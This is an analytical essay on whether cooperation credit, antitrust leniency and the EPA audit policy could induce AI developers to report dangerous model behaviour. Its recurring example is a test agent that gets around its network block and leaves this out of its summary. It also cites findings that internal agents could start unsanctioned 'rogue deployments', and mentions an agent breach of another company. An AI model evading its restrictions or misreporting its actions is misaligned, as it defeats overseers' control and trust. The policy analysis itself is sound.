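# Could Cooperation Credit Induce AI Developers to Disclose Dangerous Model Behaviour?

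## What cooperation credit is, and what only an AI developer can see

Cooperation credit is the reduction in penalty that a prosecutor or regulator grants a company for reporting its own wrongdoing, helping the investigation and fixing the problem. American prosecutors have offered it in price-fixing cases since the early 1990s and now offer it for bribery, fraud and most other corporate crime. It is unclear whether the same bargain could induce frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report dangerous behaviour in those models. Dangerous behaviour here means conduct or capabilities that have caused serious harm or show that the model could cause it, whether they appear in testing, inside the company or in public use.

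Suppose a developer is testing a new model a month before launch. The model is working as an agent, which means it carries out a long task by itself using tools such as a command line. It gets around the block on its internet access and leaves this out of its final summary. Two engineers notice when they read the logs. No customer has used the model, and nobody outside the company has been harmed or knows what happened. The engineers tell the company's lawyers, who ask what the company would get for telling the government.

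They would also ask whether the company has to tell anyone. In the United States it often does not. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported in September 2026 that there is no broad legal requirement for AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to publish it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule specific to its sector. California and New York have enacted incident-reporting statutes, but how much of this case they would cover depends on how they define an incident. The company may well be free to stay silent, so it would want something in return for disclosing.

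### Credit, safe harbours and duties to report

Self-disclosure is a company's report of its own misconduct, or of a dangerous event, to an authority that does not yet know of it. A company that answers a subpoena promptly and in full is cooperating but not self-disclosing. Leniency is any promise by an authority to reduce, waive or not seek a penalty. Cooperation credit is the kind of leniency that a company earns through its own actions.

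In a criminal case, the most generous form of credit is a declination, a decision not to prosecute. The next is a non-prosecution agreement, in which the prosecutor files no charge and the company accepts terms for some years, typically a payment and reforms to its controls. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files a charge, suspends it for the length of the agreement, and drops it at the end if the company has kept to the terms. A company that breaks a deferred prosecution agreement therefore faces a case already before a court.

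An official grants each of these after the event, having looked at the particular company. A safe harbour is a rule, set beforehand, that shields any firm from stated legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. The developer's lawyers could read the rule before deciding whether to disclose, and would have less need to guess what a prosecutor would do. A use restriction gives less protection, because it bars the use of a report as evidence against the firm that made it but lets anyone prove the same facts some other way. If the model in the example had got into another company's network, a use restriction would keep the developer's incident report out of the case, but the other company's server logs could still be used as evidence.

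Mandatory reporting involves no bargain, because a law requires the report and penalises silence. It also tends to rule out credit. DOJ's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* for US Attorneys (the federal prosecutors in each district), which a newer policy has replaced, did not treat a disclosure as voluntary or give credit for it if a regulation, a contract or an earlier settlement already required it.

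### The Justice Department's bargain

That newer policy is the US Department of Justice (DOJ) Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy. DOJ's Criminal Division had run its own version since 2016. On 10 March 2026 DOJ extended it to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which keeps a separate leniency programme. According to DOJ's press release, *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, the aim is to encourage companies to come forward so that prosecutors can pursue the individuals responsible. The policy still appeared to be in force in October 2026, when MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported a memo directing prosecutors in a new division to follow DOJ's wider corporate enforcement policies.

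According to DOJ's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a summary last updated in July 2026, the Department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily disclosed its misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right in good time, provided there were no aggravating circumstances. If there were, prosecutors may still decline after weighing them.

A disclosure is voluntary only if the Department did not already know of the misconduct and the company had no earlier obligation to disclose it, according to the law firm memo Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). It must also come before any imminent threat of discovery. Cleary Gottlieb found the definition of full cooperation largely unchanged from DOJ's 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. Under that policy, the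 company must hand over every relevant fact that legal privilege does not cover, including facts about the individuals involved, however senior. It must also preserve documents, update prosecutors as its own investigation proceeds and make staff available for interview. It starts with no credit and earns it with each act of cooperation. To put things right, it must find the root cause, run a compliance programme that works and discipline those responsible. The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offence, how far it had spread through the company, the harm it did and the company's earlier record.

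A company that satisfies all this avoids prosecution, though it must still give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate victims. If it falls short only because its good-faith report did not count as voluntary, or because of aggravating circumstances, it will normally get a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the low end of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. If that range started at $100 million, the fine would be $25 million to $50 million. Lawyers call this the "near miss" category, but in safety work a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and did not.

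The Department's first declination under the new policy came within a week and went to Balt, a French maker of medical devices. According to National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026), Balt found in an internal investigation that it had bribed a physician at a French hospital to secure purchases. It reported the bribery, disciplined people, tightened its controls, ended some business relationships and gave up the proceeds.

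For an AI developer, who receives the report matters more than the size of the discount. A report made only to a federal regulator, a state or local government or a civil enforcement agency generally does not qualify as voluntary self-disclosure (Paul, Weiss, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026), although prosecutors may count it towards cooperation. Telling a state safety office everything would therefore not secure a developer a declination from federal prosecutors.

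*Recalibrating The Disclosure Decision*, a critique by the law firm Steptoe, argues that the Department describes the rewards for disclosure in detail but largely ignores the downsides of disclosing and the likelihood that the government would have found out anyway. The government could plausibly discover a bribe without the company's disclosure, since the physician knows about it and a colleague or an auditor may too. When a model behaves dangerously in testing, the only people who know may be a handful of the developer's own staff.

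### What the developer knows

A developer observes a model for a long time before the public can use it. During the training run, the long computation that sets the model's internal parameters, staff can save intermediate versions and compare them, so they can see a bad habit appear and perhaps disappear. They run internal evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, including its skill at hacking or helping to make weapons. They know which of those tests they ran twice and which they dropped. They also hold the agent logs, which record the commands the model issued, the messages it sent, and often its chain of thought (the working text a model writes on the way to an answer). In the example above, the logs are the only way to tell whether the model got through a gap in the network settings by accident or went looking for it.

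Developers also deploy models internally, often before release, and the internal version can differ from the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies' researchers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal system read proprietary code, change experimental code or launch training runs. The internal model may also be more capable. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model, capable of a gold-medal performance in the leading international mathematics competition, that it would not release for months.

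Kwon and Casper's central point is that a public product produces signals whether or not its maker wants it to, through user complaints, independent research, press coverage and the attention of rivals. Internal use produces none of these, and regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. A bad result in a closed test has no victim outside the developer, unlike the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

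This can be overstated, since employees talk and some leave. But Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, by a researcher who hears the rumours and speaks regularly to staff at the leading companies, reports that insiders still have access to information that reaches the writer "only later or never". A prosecutor's office is unlikely to do better than such a well-connected specialist.

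The best evidence of what happens inside AI companies comes from an exercise they agreed to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. No outsider could have reached this serious finding without the companies' consent. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact what it had shared. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the gap highly relevant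 to its conclusions about risk. The companies had no power to approve the final public report, however, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

### What a system card leaves out

Most of what the public learns about a model's safety comes from its system card, a report that the developer publishes, usually at release. The card gives results from tests of dangerous capabilities, describes the safeguards and sometimes recounts troubling conduct that testers saw. It does not normally include the logs, so readers cannot check the account against them. System cards are also not a good guide to models that the company uses but never releases. The developer chooses the tests and writes the text, so it could cover the incident in the example by writing only that the model occasionally got round network restrictions in testing. That would be true, but a regulator could not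 tell from it whether to worry.

Internal use is the largest gap. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Legislatures have acted since then. California's statute requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that these are confidential and describe risk without the underlying evaluation data, and that nobody independently verifies them. The policy institute IAPS proposes in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that a developer write a report justifying safety whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In April 2026, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, still found little guidance on which facts such documents should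 contain. They suggest covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, with some of the information in public system cards and some in private reports to regulators.

### Forgiving what may not be an offence

A developer's own report is therefore unusually valuable, but cooperation credit may not induce one. Credit presupposes that the company has done something an authority could punish, as Balt had when it paid a bribe. In the example, the developer's model got past a network block on the company's own machines, and it is hard to identify a crime in that. The model cannot be a defendant, so any offence has to be the company's, and the available legal theories require more than the model's behaviour. CNA's explainer suggests that the Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime, but that theory requires a crime.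 It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could act against a company that conceals known dangers or misdescribes its safeguards, but that requires deception. If neither is present, a declination is a promise not to bring a case that the prosecutor did not have, and the lawyers would be right to see no value in it.

A legislature could create the missing offence by requiring developers to report such behaviour and penalising those who stay silent. But the Justice Department does not count a disclosure as voluntary if the company was already obliged to make it, so a developer that reported on time would earn no credit. Credit would be available only to companies that reported late or reported more than the law required. The outcome may depend on the policy's wording. The 2025 text refers to an obligation to disclose to the Department itself, so a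 developer required to notify a state agency might still be able to make a separate, voluntary report to federal prosecutors. The older US Attorneys' policy referred to obligations under any regulation or contract, which would probably have ruled this out.

In a bribery case the law defines the offence, several people could expose it, and prosecutors plainly have a charge they can drop. None of that can be assumed for a model's behaviour in a test. A bargain that would draw out reports of it depends on four conditions:

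1. A reportable event: some rule must define which model behaviour counts, clearly enough for the developer's lawyers to tell whether what the engineers saw falls under it.
2. Detection: the developer must face a real chance that an authority will learn of the behaviour even if the company says nothing.
3. An authority able to forgive: a public body must hold a penalty that would otherwise fall on the developer, and have the legal power to reduce or waive it.
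4. Civil protection: the report must not expose the developer to private lawsuits that cost it more than the leniency saves.

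## When disclosure pays: the developer's calculation

Each of these four conditions changes a number in a calculation that the developer's lawyers can write down. They compare two expected costs, an expected cost being the size of a loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A company that conceals an event pays only if somebody finds out. A company that discloses gives up the hope of escaping altogether in exchange for a smaller fine, and it may also hand private plaintiffs their case. The calculation uses five quantities:

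- F is the fine, or the money value of any other public penalty for the event.
- L is the damages the company would owe in civil suits.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that an authority learns of the event although the company conceals it.
- c is the share of the fine that the authority forgives in return for disclosure, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- q is the chance that disclosure leads to the civil damages.

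Concealing costs p(F + L), because a company whose secret comes out pays both the fine and the damages. Disclosing costs (1 − c)F + qL, which is the unforgiven part of the fine plus the damages weighted by the chance that they follow. A company that cares only about money discloses when

(1 − c)F + qL < p(F + L)

In an illustrative case, a developer could face a $1 million fine and $50 million in damages, with a 0.2 probability of detection and an even chance that disclosure leads to lawsuits. The expected cost of concealment is 0.2 × $51 million, or $10.2 million. The expected cost of disclosure is $25 million even if the authority forgives the whole fine, because there is still an even chance of paying the damages. The company therefore keeps quiet, however lenient the prosecutor is. The table compares this case with two variations, one in which a law makes it harder for plaintiffs to use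 the report and one in which detection is more likely.

| Case | Concealing | Disclosing, whole fine forgiven | Disclosing, no credit | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.5 | $10.2m | $25m | $26m | Conceal |
| p = 0.2, q = 0.1 | $10.2m | $5m | $6m | Disclose, with or without credit |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | $25.5m | $25m | $26m | Disclose, but only with credit |

Civil protection makes the largest difference. Once q falls to 0.1, the company would disclose even if the authority forgave nothing. Credit changes the company's decision only when p and q are both 0.5, and then by a margin of half a million dollars.

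Credit is never worth more than the penalty it remits, which here is $1 million. It can therefore change the developer's decision only if the cost of concealing falls between qL and F + qL, a range $1 million wide. If q is 0.5, the chance of discovery, p, would have to be between about 49 and 51 per cent, and no lawyer can estimate it that precisely.

A larger fine widens the gap. If the fine is $100 million and the other figures are the same as in the first row, concealing costs $30 million. Disclosing costs $125 million without credit and $25 million if prosecutors waive the fine, so a waiver would induce disclosure. The Justice Department's largest partial discount, 75 per cent, would not induce it, because disclosing would still cost $50 million.

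If the model's behaviour broke no law, F is zero and credit is worth nothing. The company then compares qL with pL, and disclosure pays only if it makes the damages less likely than silence does. In the example of the agent that got round its network block, nobody outside the company was harmed, so L is also zero and both sides of the inequality are zero. Costs outside the formula, such as bad publicity or a delayed launch, would then decide whether the company discloses.

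Civil protection cannot reduce q below the chance that a victim would have discovered the event and proved its case unaided, for instance from its own server logs.

### Why a discount can draw out a confession

The inequality extends a result that Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proved in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their basic model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines each person with probability p, at some cost per examination, and anyone it catches pays a sanction s. Kaplow and Shavell then let people report themselves and pay a smaller, certain sanction r. A guilty person reports if r is no more than ps. If s is $10 million and p is 20 per cent, a guilty person reports when r is $2 million or less.

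If the authority sets r equal to ps, violators expect to pay the same whether or not they report, so the threat deters them as much as before. The authority also saves the money it would have spent examining those who come forward. Violators who dislike risk gain too, because they pay a fixed sum instead of risking a larger one.

This requires a discount of 1 − p of the sanction, the same result as the inequality when L is zero. If the probability of detection is 20 per cent, the authority must forgive at least 80 per cent of the sanction. A 75 per cent discount works only if p is at least 25 per cent, and a 50 per cent discount only if p is at least 50 per cent. For this reason, Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small. They also concluded that the reduction should be large for a suspect who confesses while the police have little evidence and small for one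 who waits until they have a lot.

Several of their assumptions fit an AI developer badly. They assume that one authority controls the only sanction, whereas in the first example above the authority controls $1 million of a possible $51 million. They also assume that the authority examines people, but no regulator routinely inspects developers' internal models. And they assume that the maximum sanction is at least as large as the harm, but a $1 million fine would be far smaller than the harm from a serious incident. Their analysis covers accidental as well as intentional harm, including the case of someone who takes precautions and reports the harm when an accident happens, so it can accommodate a developer whose model misbehaves despite its safeguards. A near miss is harder to fit in, because it has done no harm to sanction.

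In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the person who reports still pays ps. Charging less than that makes reporting more attractive but also lowers the penalty for the act itself. In the second row of the table, the developer's expected cost from an incident falls from $10.2 million to $5 million, so the developer has less reason to spend money on preventing one. A regulator might accept this in order to learn about dangerous behaviour early, but it is a drawback of combining full credit with strong civil protection.

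### How liability can punish a company for looking

The analysis so far has assumed that the company knows what happened. A developer often does not know until somebody runs a test or reads the agent logs, and looking can increase what the company owes. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) developed it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, which compares ways of making companies liable for their employees' wrongs.

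They describe two opposing effects of monitoring. It deters some employees, so the company must answer for fewer wrongs, but it also makes the government more likely to catch the wrongs that still occur. In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor, and the government detects one wrong in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If the company monitors, only three employees break the law, but the government detects half of these wrongs, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore does better not to monitor. Raising the fine widens the gap, because the company expects to pay more fines if it monitors.

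The government benefits from the company's monitoring because it can subpoena the records, and the company cannot refuse by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Arlen and Kraakman cite the case of Princeton Newport, a securities firm, in which the government used the firm's trading records and its recordings of traders' telephone calls against it. An AI developer's agent logs closely resemble those recordings.

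Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the company did its duty to monitor, investigate and report. Suppose the company pays nothing if it monitors properly, and otherwise pays a fine of twice the cost of monitoring for each wrong detected. With five wrongs and a one-in-five chance of detecting each, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine, which is more than monitoring would cost, so the company is better off monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman, however, prefer high penalties that are reduced, but not to zero, for companies that do their duty, because a company that never pays for the harm it causes will engage in too much of the harmful activity.

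This argument supports cooperation credit in principle, but some of its assumptions do not hold when the wrongdoer is a model. An employee who knows that the company records his calls may behave better for fear of dismissal or prosecution. Monitoring a model reduces misconduct mainly if the developer uses what it learns to retrain or restrict the model. Arlen and Kraakman's analysis of accidental wrongs also assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was at fault. The theories available against AI developers tend to require recklessness, knowledge or deception. Monitoring could then be even riskier for the developer than in their example, because the logs might give the prosecutor the missing proof of knowledge.

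A duty to monitor also needs a standard that courts can apply. Arlen and Kraakman expect this to be difficult where an industry has no standard monitoring technology and where the quality of monitoring depends on human effort. Both are true of tests for dangerous model behaviour, which developers largely design for themselves. Arlen and Kraakman argue, however, that even a poorly specified duty will induce some monitoring, while strict liability may induce none.

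The firm in Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) is closer to the developer's position, because it does not know what harm its operations cause, or how to repair it, until it pays for an investigation. Their leading example is the brewer Coors, which discovered through a costly review of its Colorado plant that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state agency, which would never otherwise have known about the emissions, then used Coors's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

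To put numbers on their argument, suppose that a fault does $10 million of harm and costs $6 million to repair. The regulator would detect it 40 per cent of the time if the company had investigated and left a paper trail, and 20 per cent if it had not. With a fine of $25 million, a company that has investigated faces an expected penalty of $10 million, so it makes the repair. A company that has not investigated expects to pay only $5 million, so it saves money by remaining ignorant, even if the investigation is free.

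In principle, the solution is to fine the ignorant company more. In this example, a $50 million fine would raise its expected penalty to $10 million as well. Regulators can seldom observe how hard a company looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose inferring it from things regulators can observe, such as how the violation came to light. If internal investigations tend to leave revealing documents behind, the regulator should impose a much lower fine when such a document led it to the violation than when it found the violation without one. A regulator of AI developers could likewise treat a company more leniently if its detailed logs exposed the incident than if it had kept no logs.

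Their assumption of initial ignorance fits AI very well, but two others do not. They assume that an investigation reveals the harm with certainty, but testing a model only samples its behaviour and can miss the dangerous part. They also assume that no legal limit constrains the fine, but a statute that caps the penalty at $1 million would rule out the $50 million fine that makes ignorance expensive.

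### The decision to look and the decision to tell

A company therefore decides both whether to look for dangerous behaviour and whether to disclose what it finds, and a rule that improves one decision can worsen the other. Suppose that in the first example the event has already happened but nobody has read the logs. With fewer people aware of it and less on paper, the detection probability might be 0.1 instead of 0.2. The expected cost of leaving the logs unread is then $5.1 million, compared with $10.2 million for reading them and keeping quiet.

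Now suppose that a new law adds a $100 million penalty for failing to report an event that the company knows about. Concealing a known event now has an expected cost of 0.2 × $151 million, or $30.2 million, so a company that has read its logs will report, even without credit, at a cost of $26 million. But the law has also made reading the logs more expensive, while a company that never reads them does not know about the event and still has an expected cost of $5.1 million.

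In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a duty to report under AI legislation arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule says what the assessment must include, a company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. Writing after the Hugging Face breach, they want much wider reporting duties than existing state laws contain, along with minimum requirements for the assessments.

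Minimum testing works by penalising a company for not looking, and the penalty has to be large enough. With full credit, reading the logs and reporting an event costs the company $25 million, which is $19.9 million more than leaving them unread. If one set of logs in ten contained such an event, the expected penalty for not reading them would have to exceed about $2 million before the company preferred to read them, so a certain fine of $1 million would be too small. It helps that an authority can probably check whether a required test took place more easily than it can discover what an unreported test revealed.

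Even so, a company can satisfy a testing requirement with a weak test. Pfaff and Sanchirico see a similar problem with rewards for disclosure. A firm might report minor violations to distract the regulator from serious ones, or invent a moderate violation without having investigated. Rewards for disclosure therefore depend on the regulator's ability to verify reports, which for an AI model requires access to the logs.

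The calculation probably overstates the temptation to stop testing altogether. Developers need tests to find out whether their products work, and a model that escapes its restrictions can damage the developer's own systems. Developers are more likely to be tempted to keep logs for less time, search them less widely and put less in writing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for having uncovered a problem. That would make it less risky to disclose problems, and therefore less risky to look for them.

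### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the developer has a single set of interests. Arlen and Kraakman concede that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the cost of preventing and policing misconduct but do not directly pay the fines. They argue that this makes every kind of corporate liability less effective but does not change which kind is best, and that the remedy is to add incentives for individuals, such as bounties for employees who report wrongdoing.

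Whether a developer discloses could depend on how its managers' interests differ from the company's. The executives who make the decision may be the people full cooperation would expose, and a declination for the company does not protect them. The two engineers who read the logs also have their own interests, and if either might go to the authorities, p rises for everyone else.

Nobody at the company knows p, and the authority knows less about it than the company does. Kaplow and Shavell offer two explanations for silence. Some people underestimate their chance of being caught, and others know from their own circumstances that it is low. Better information would lead the first group to disclose, but not the second. A developer that knows that only two engineers saw the behaviour is in the second group.

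If an authority offers every company the same 75 per cent discount, then even without civil suits only those with a detection probability above 25 per cent will come forward. The authority would hear about the events most likely to surface anyway and miss the best hidden ones. As more employees learn of an event, p rises and disclosure starts to look worthwhile, but by then the report may come too late to count as voluntary.

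Reputation may push a developer towards disclosure or away from it. A company that reports a problem promptly may earn some trust, and the public may forgive an accident more readily than a cover-up. But disclosure guarantees that the bad news becomes public, while competitors with similar problems can stay silent and look safer. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

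Suppose that candid disclosure would cost the developer $10 million in lost business and an exposed cover-up would cost $80 million. If the probability of detection is 0.2, a cover-up has an expected cost of $16 million, so the developer has a reputational reason to disclose. If the probability is 0.1, the expected cost is $8 million, so the developer has a reputational reason to stay silent. In general, if the probability of detection is p, the developer has a reputational reason to disclose only if an exposed cover-up would do more than 1/p times the damage of a candid report. That means more than five times when p is 0.2 and more than twenty times when p is 0.05.

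## Disclosure bargains in antitrust, environmental law and aviation

A company in a price-fixing cartel weighs the same consequences of disclosure as a developer that has found dangerous behaviour in a closed test, except that other companies share its secret. American antitrust prosecutors based their disclosure bargain on that difference. Environmental regulators and aviation authorities usually deal with one company or one pilot at a time, so they have had to make disclosure worthwhile in other ways.

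### Antitrust leniency

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Such agreements are crimes under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Since August 1993 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has offered leniency to companies that confess. *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, sets out the current terms, which give a company two routes to leniency.

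Type A leniency is for a company that confesses before the division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. A company that coerced anyone into the cartel, or clearly led or started it, does not qualify. The company must report promptly once it discovers the conduct, and the confession must come from the company itself, not just from a few executives. It must also cooperate throughout the investigation, do its best to compensate victims and improve its compliance programme. In return, the division charges neither the company nor any current director, officer or employee who cooperates.

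Type B is for a company that misses one of these conditions, for instance because an investigation has already begun. The company must be the first to qualify, the division must not yet have evidence likely to convict it, and prosecutors must be satisfied that leniency would not be unfair to the others. Prosecutors can then decide whether to protect the company's staff.

A company can apply before it has all the facts. Its lawyer can ask for a "marker", which holds the company's place in line. The lawyer does this by describing the general nature of the conduct, naming the product or industry and identifying the client. No other member of the cartel can get a marker while the first is in place. When the company has supplied enough information, the division issues a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally follows once the investigation and any prosecutions are over.

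A company that comes forward second may cooperate and hope for a lower sentence, but it cannot get a declination. Each member's estimate of its chance of being caught therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose five companies run a cartel, and each thinks any one of the other four has a 10 per cent chance of confessing this year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them confesses is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, not counting the chance that investigators find the cartel themselves. If the members trust each other less and put the figure at 20 per cent, the total is about 59 per cent. A company that fears being caught is also more likely to confess, which gives the others more reason to worry.

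A cartel member with immunity from prosecution can still face civil suits. The cartel's customers can sue for treble damages, three times their loss, and the members are jointly and severally liable, so a customer can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA), which Congress made permanent in 2020, limits what a successful leniency applicant owes a plaintiff to the actual damages attributable to its own sales. The other members remain liable as before. The cap does not apply when a state sues for its own losses.

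To earn the cap, the applicant must help the people suing it by giving them a full account of what it knows, handing over every potentially relevant document and doing its best to make cooperating staff available for interviews and testimony. The court decides whether the help was satisfactory and must consider whether it was timely.

Suppose that the five cartel members have equal sales and overcharged their customers by $100 million in all. Any one of them could face a judgment of $300 million, but a leniency applicant that satisfies the court owes at most $20 million. Suppose also that each member would face a criminal fine of $50 million and would in practice pay treble damages only on its own sales, or $60 million. If the probability of detection is 34 per cent, staying silent has an expected cost of about $37 million. Before ACPERA, a company that confessed would have paid $60 million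 in damages even with the whole fine forgiven, so it would have stayed silent. Under ACPERA it would pay $20 million, so it confesses.

The evidence that companies responded this way is weak. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Antitrust Division received 78 leniency applications in the six years before ACPERA and 81 in the six years after. Division officials considered this the most relevant measure of the statute's effect. After ACPERA, more of the successful applicants did report crimes that the division had not known about, which is the kind of disclosure an AI regulator would want most. The totals also don't show how many cartels there were to confess, so ACPERA may have had more effect than they suggest. But the statute partly weakens its own incentive, because it lowers the damages,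 L, while requiring the applicant to help the plaintiffs prove their case, which pushes q, the chance of paying those damages, towards 1. GAO also recorded disagreements over how much cooperation applicants owed plaintiffs, and when.

Leniency itself has a better record. In a 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, then the division's acting head of criminal enforcement, credited it with detecting more international cartels than any other tool the division has. The Justice Department (2020) reported that the division's prosecutions from fiscal years 2010 to 2019 led to over $9 billion in criminal fines and penalties and jail terms for more than 250 people, though these totals cover all its criminal cases, not only those that began with a confession. Confessions have reportedly declined more recently. According to *Need for Speed* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Parker Poe, the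 decline prompted the division to start paying whistleblowers.

### What could replace a rival confessor

A developer whose model misbehaves in a test usually has no co-conspirator. Other developers may have seen similar behaviour in their own models, but a company that reports its own model proves nothing against them, although it might lead a regulator to question them. The developer therefore lacks the fear that produced a 34 per cent detection probability in the cartel. Copying the antitrust conditions word for word would also exclude any company that acted alone, because those conditions bar the clear originator of the wrongdoing.

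Employees are the nearest substitute. Under the Antitrust Division's reward programme, an informant normally receives 15 to 30 per cent of the criminal fine if the fine or its equivalent is at least $1 million, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Awards $1 Million in First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Payment*. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Antitrust Division Issues First-Ever Award Under Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) reported that the first payment, in January 2026, was $1 million for information that led to a $3.28 million fine. The case concerned bid-rigging in online auctions of used vehicles.

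Glad described the programme as a second race, "insider against company", alongside the race between companies. He expected it to matter most when competitors collude through software. Only a few executives may know about a traditional cartel, but engineers, data scientists, product managers and account managers all know something about a pricing tool, and any of them might call the division first. A company that spends several weeks deciding whether to confess could lose its chance of leniency because an employee has already reported the conduct.

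An AI developer's staff could put the same pressure on their employer, but the antitrust reward would not reach them. It is a share of a criminal fine, and a model that gets round a network block in a test may not expose anyone to a fine. The U.S. statute that forbids employers to retaliate against antitrust informants covers only reports of antitrust violations and related crimes, so an engineer who reported a dangerous model would need other protection. An engineer who has done nothing wrong also faces no such risk of prosecution as a cartel member does by waiting too long to report. A legislature would therefore have to offer a reward, protect the engineer's job, or rely on conscience.

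Victims can compete with the developer to report an event if it leaves traces on their systems, as the breach of Hugging Face did, but not if it happens in a closed test. Outside evaluators may learn about the test, but usually only with the developer's consent, as in METR's exercise, and under the developer's confidentiality terms. An evaluator would pressure the developer to report first, as a rival confessor does, only if a law or the evaluator's contract let it report to an authority without the developer's permission.

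Two parts of the antitrust bargain do not depend on a race between companies to report first. The first is the marker, which a developer could file on the day its engineers flag a suspicious log. It could then investigate for some weeks without the risk that an employee's call to the authorities in the meantime would make its report involuntary. The second is Type A's automatic protection for staff who cooperate. A declination for the company alone does not protect the executives who decide whether to disclose.

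### The EPA Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals mainly with companies that broke a rule by themselves, so it cannot play conspirators off against each other. Its Audit Policy relies on a large, predictable discount. Civil penalties under US environmental law generally have two parts, one based on the "gravity" of the violation and the other meant to take back what the company gained by not complying. According to EPA, a company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity part, though the agency may still collect the economic gain. The conditions are:

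1. The company found the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
2. It did not find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law sets a shorter deadline.
4. It did so before EPA or another regulator would probably have found the violation, whether by its own investigation or from a third party.
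5. It corrected the violation and repaired the damage, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, did not present a possible imminent and substantial endangerment, and did not breach the terms of an order or consent agreement.
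9. The company cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first, systematic discovery, pays 25 per cent of the gravity part of the penalty. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the applicable conditions, which here do not include systematic discovery.

Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off new equipment and the gravity part of its penalty would be $500,000. If EPA discovered the violation itself, the factory could owe $700,000. If the factory found it in an audit and met the other conditions, it would owe at most $200,000. If it came across the violation by chance and reported it, it would owe at most $325,000. The $125,000 difference rewards the factory for auditing, which works against the disincentive to monitor that Arlen and Kraakman identified. EPA also promises not to make routine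 requests for audit reports, which gives companies less reason to fear that an audit will produce the evidence against them.

The two-part penalty could suit AI. If a developer skipped a required safeguard to launch early, a regulator could waive the punitive part of the penalty but still take back what the developer gained. Competitors that paid for the safeguard would then not lose out by complying. However, the value of an earlier launch is much harder to estimate than the price of a filter.

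Rules for AI developers could also borrow the EPA's disclosure deadline, which EPA (2000) lengthened to 21 days. The period begins when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. Under a similar rule, the period for the developer whose AI agent got round its network block would begin when the two engineers read the logs, even if nobody had yet told the lawyers or the chief executive. Managers could not extend the deadline by staying uninformed, though they could still discourage anyone from reading the logs.

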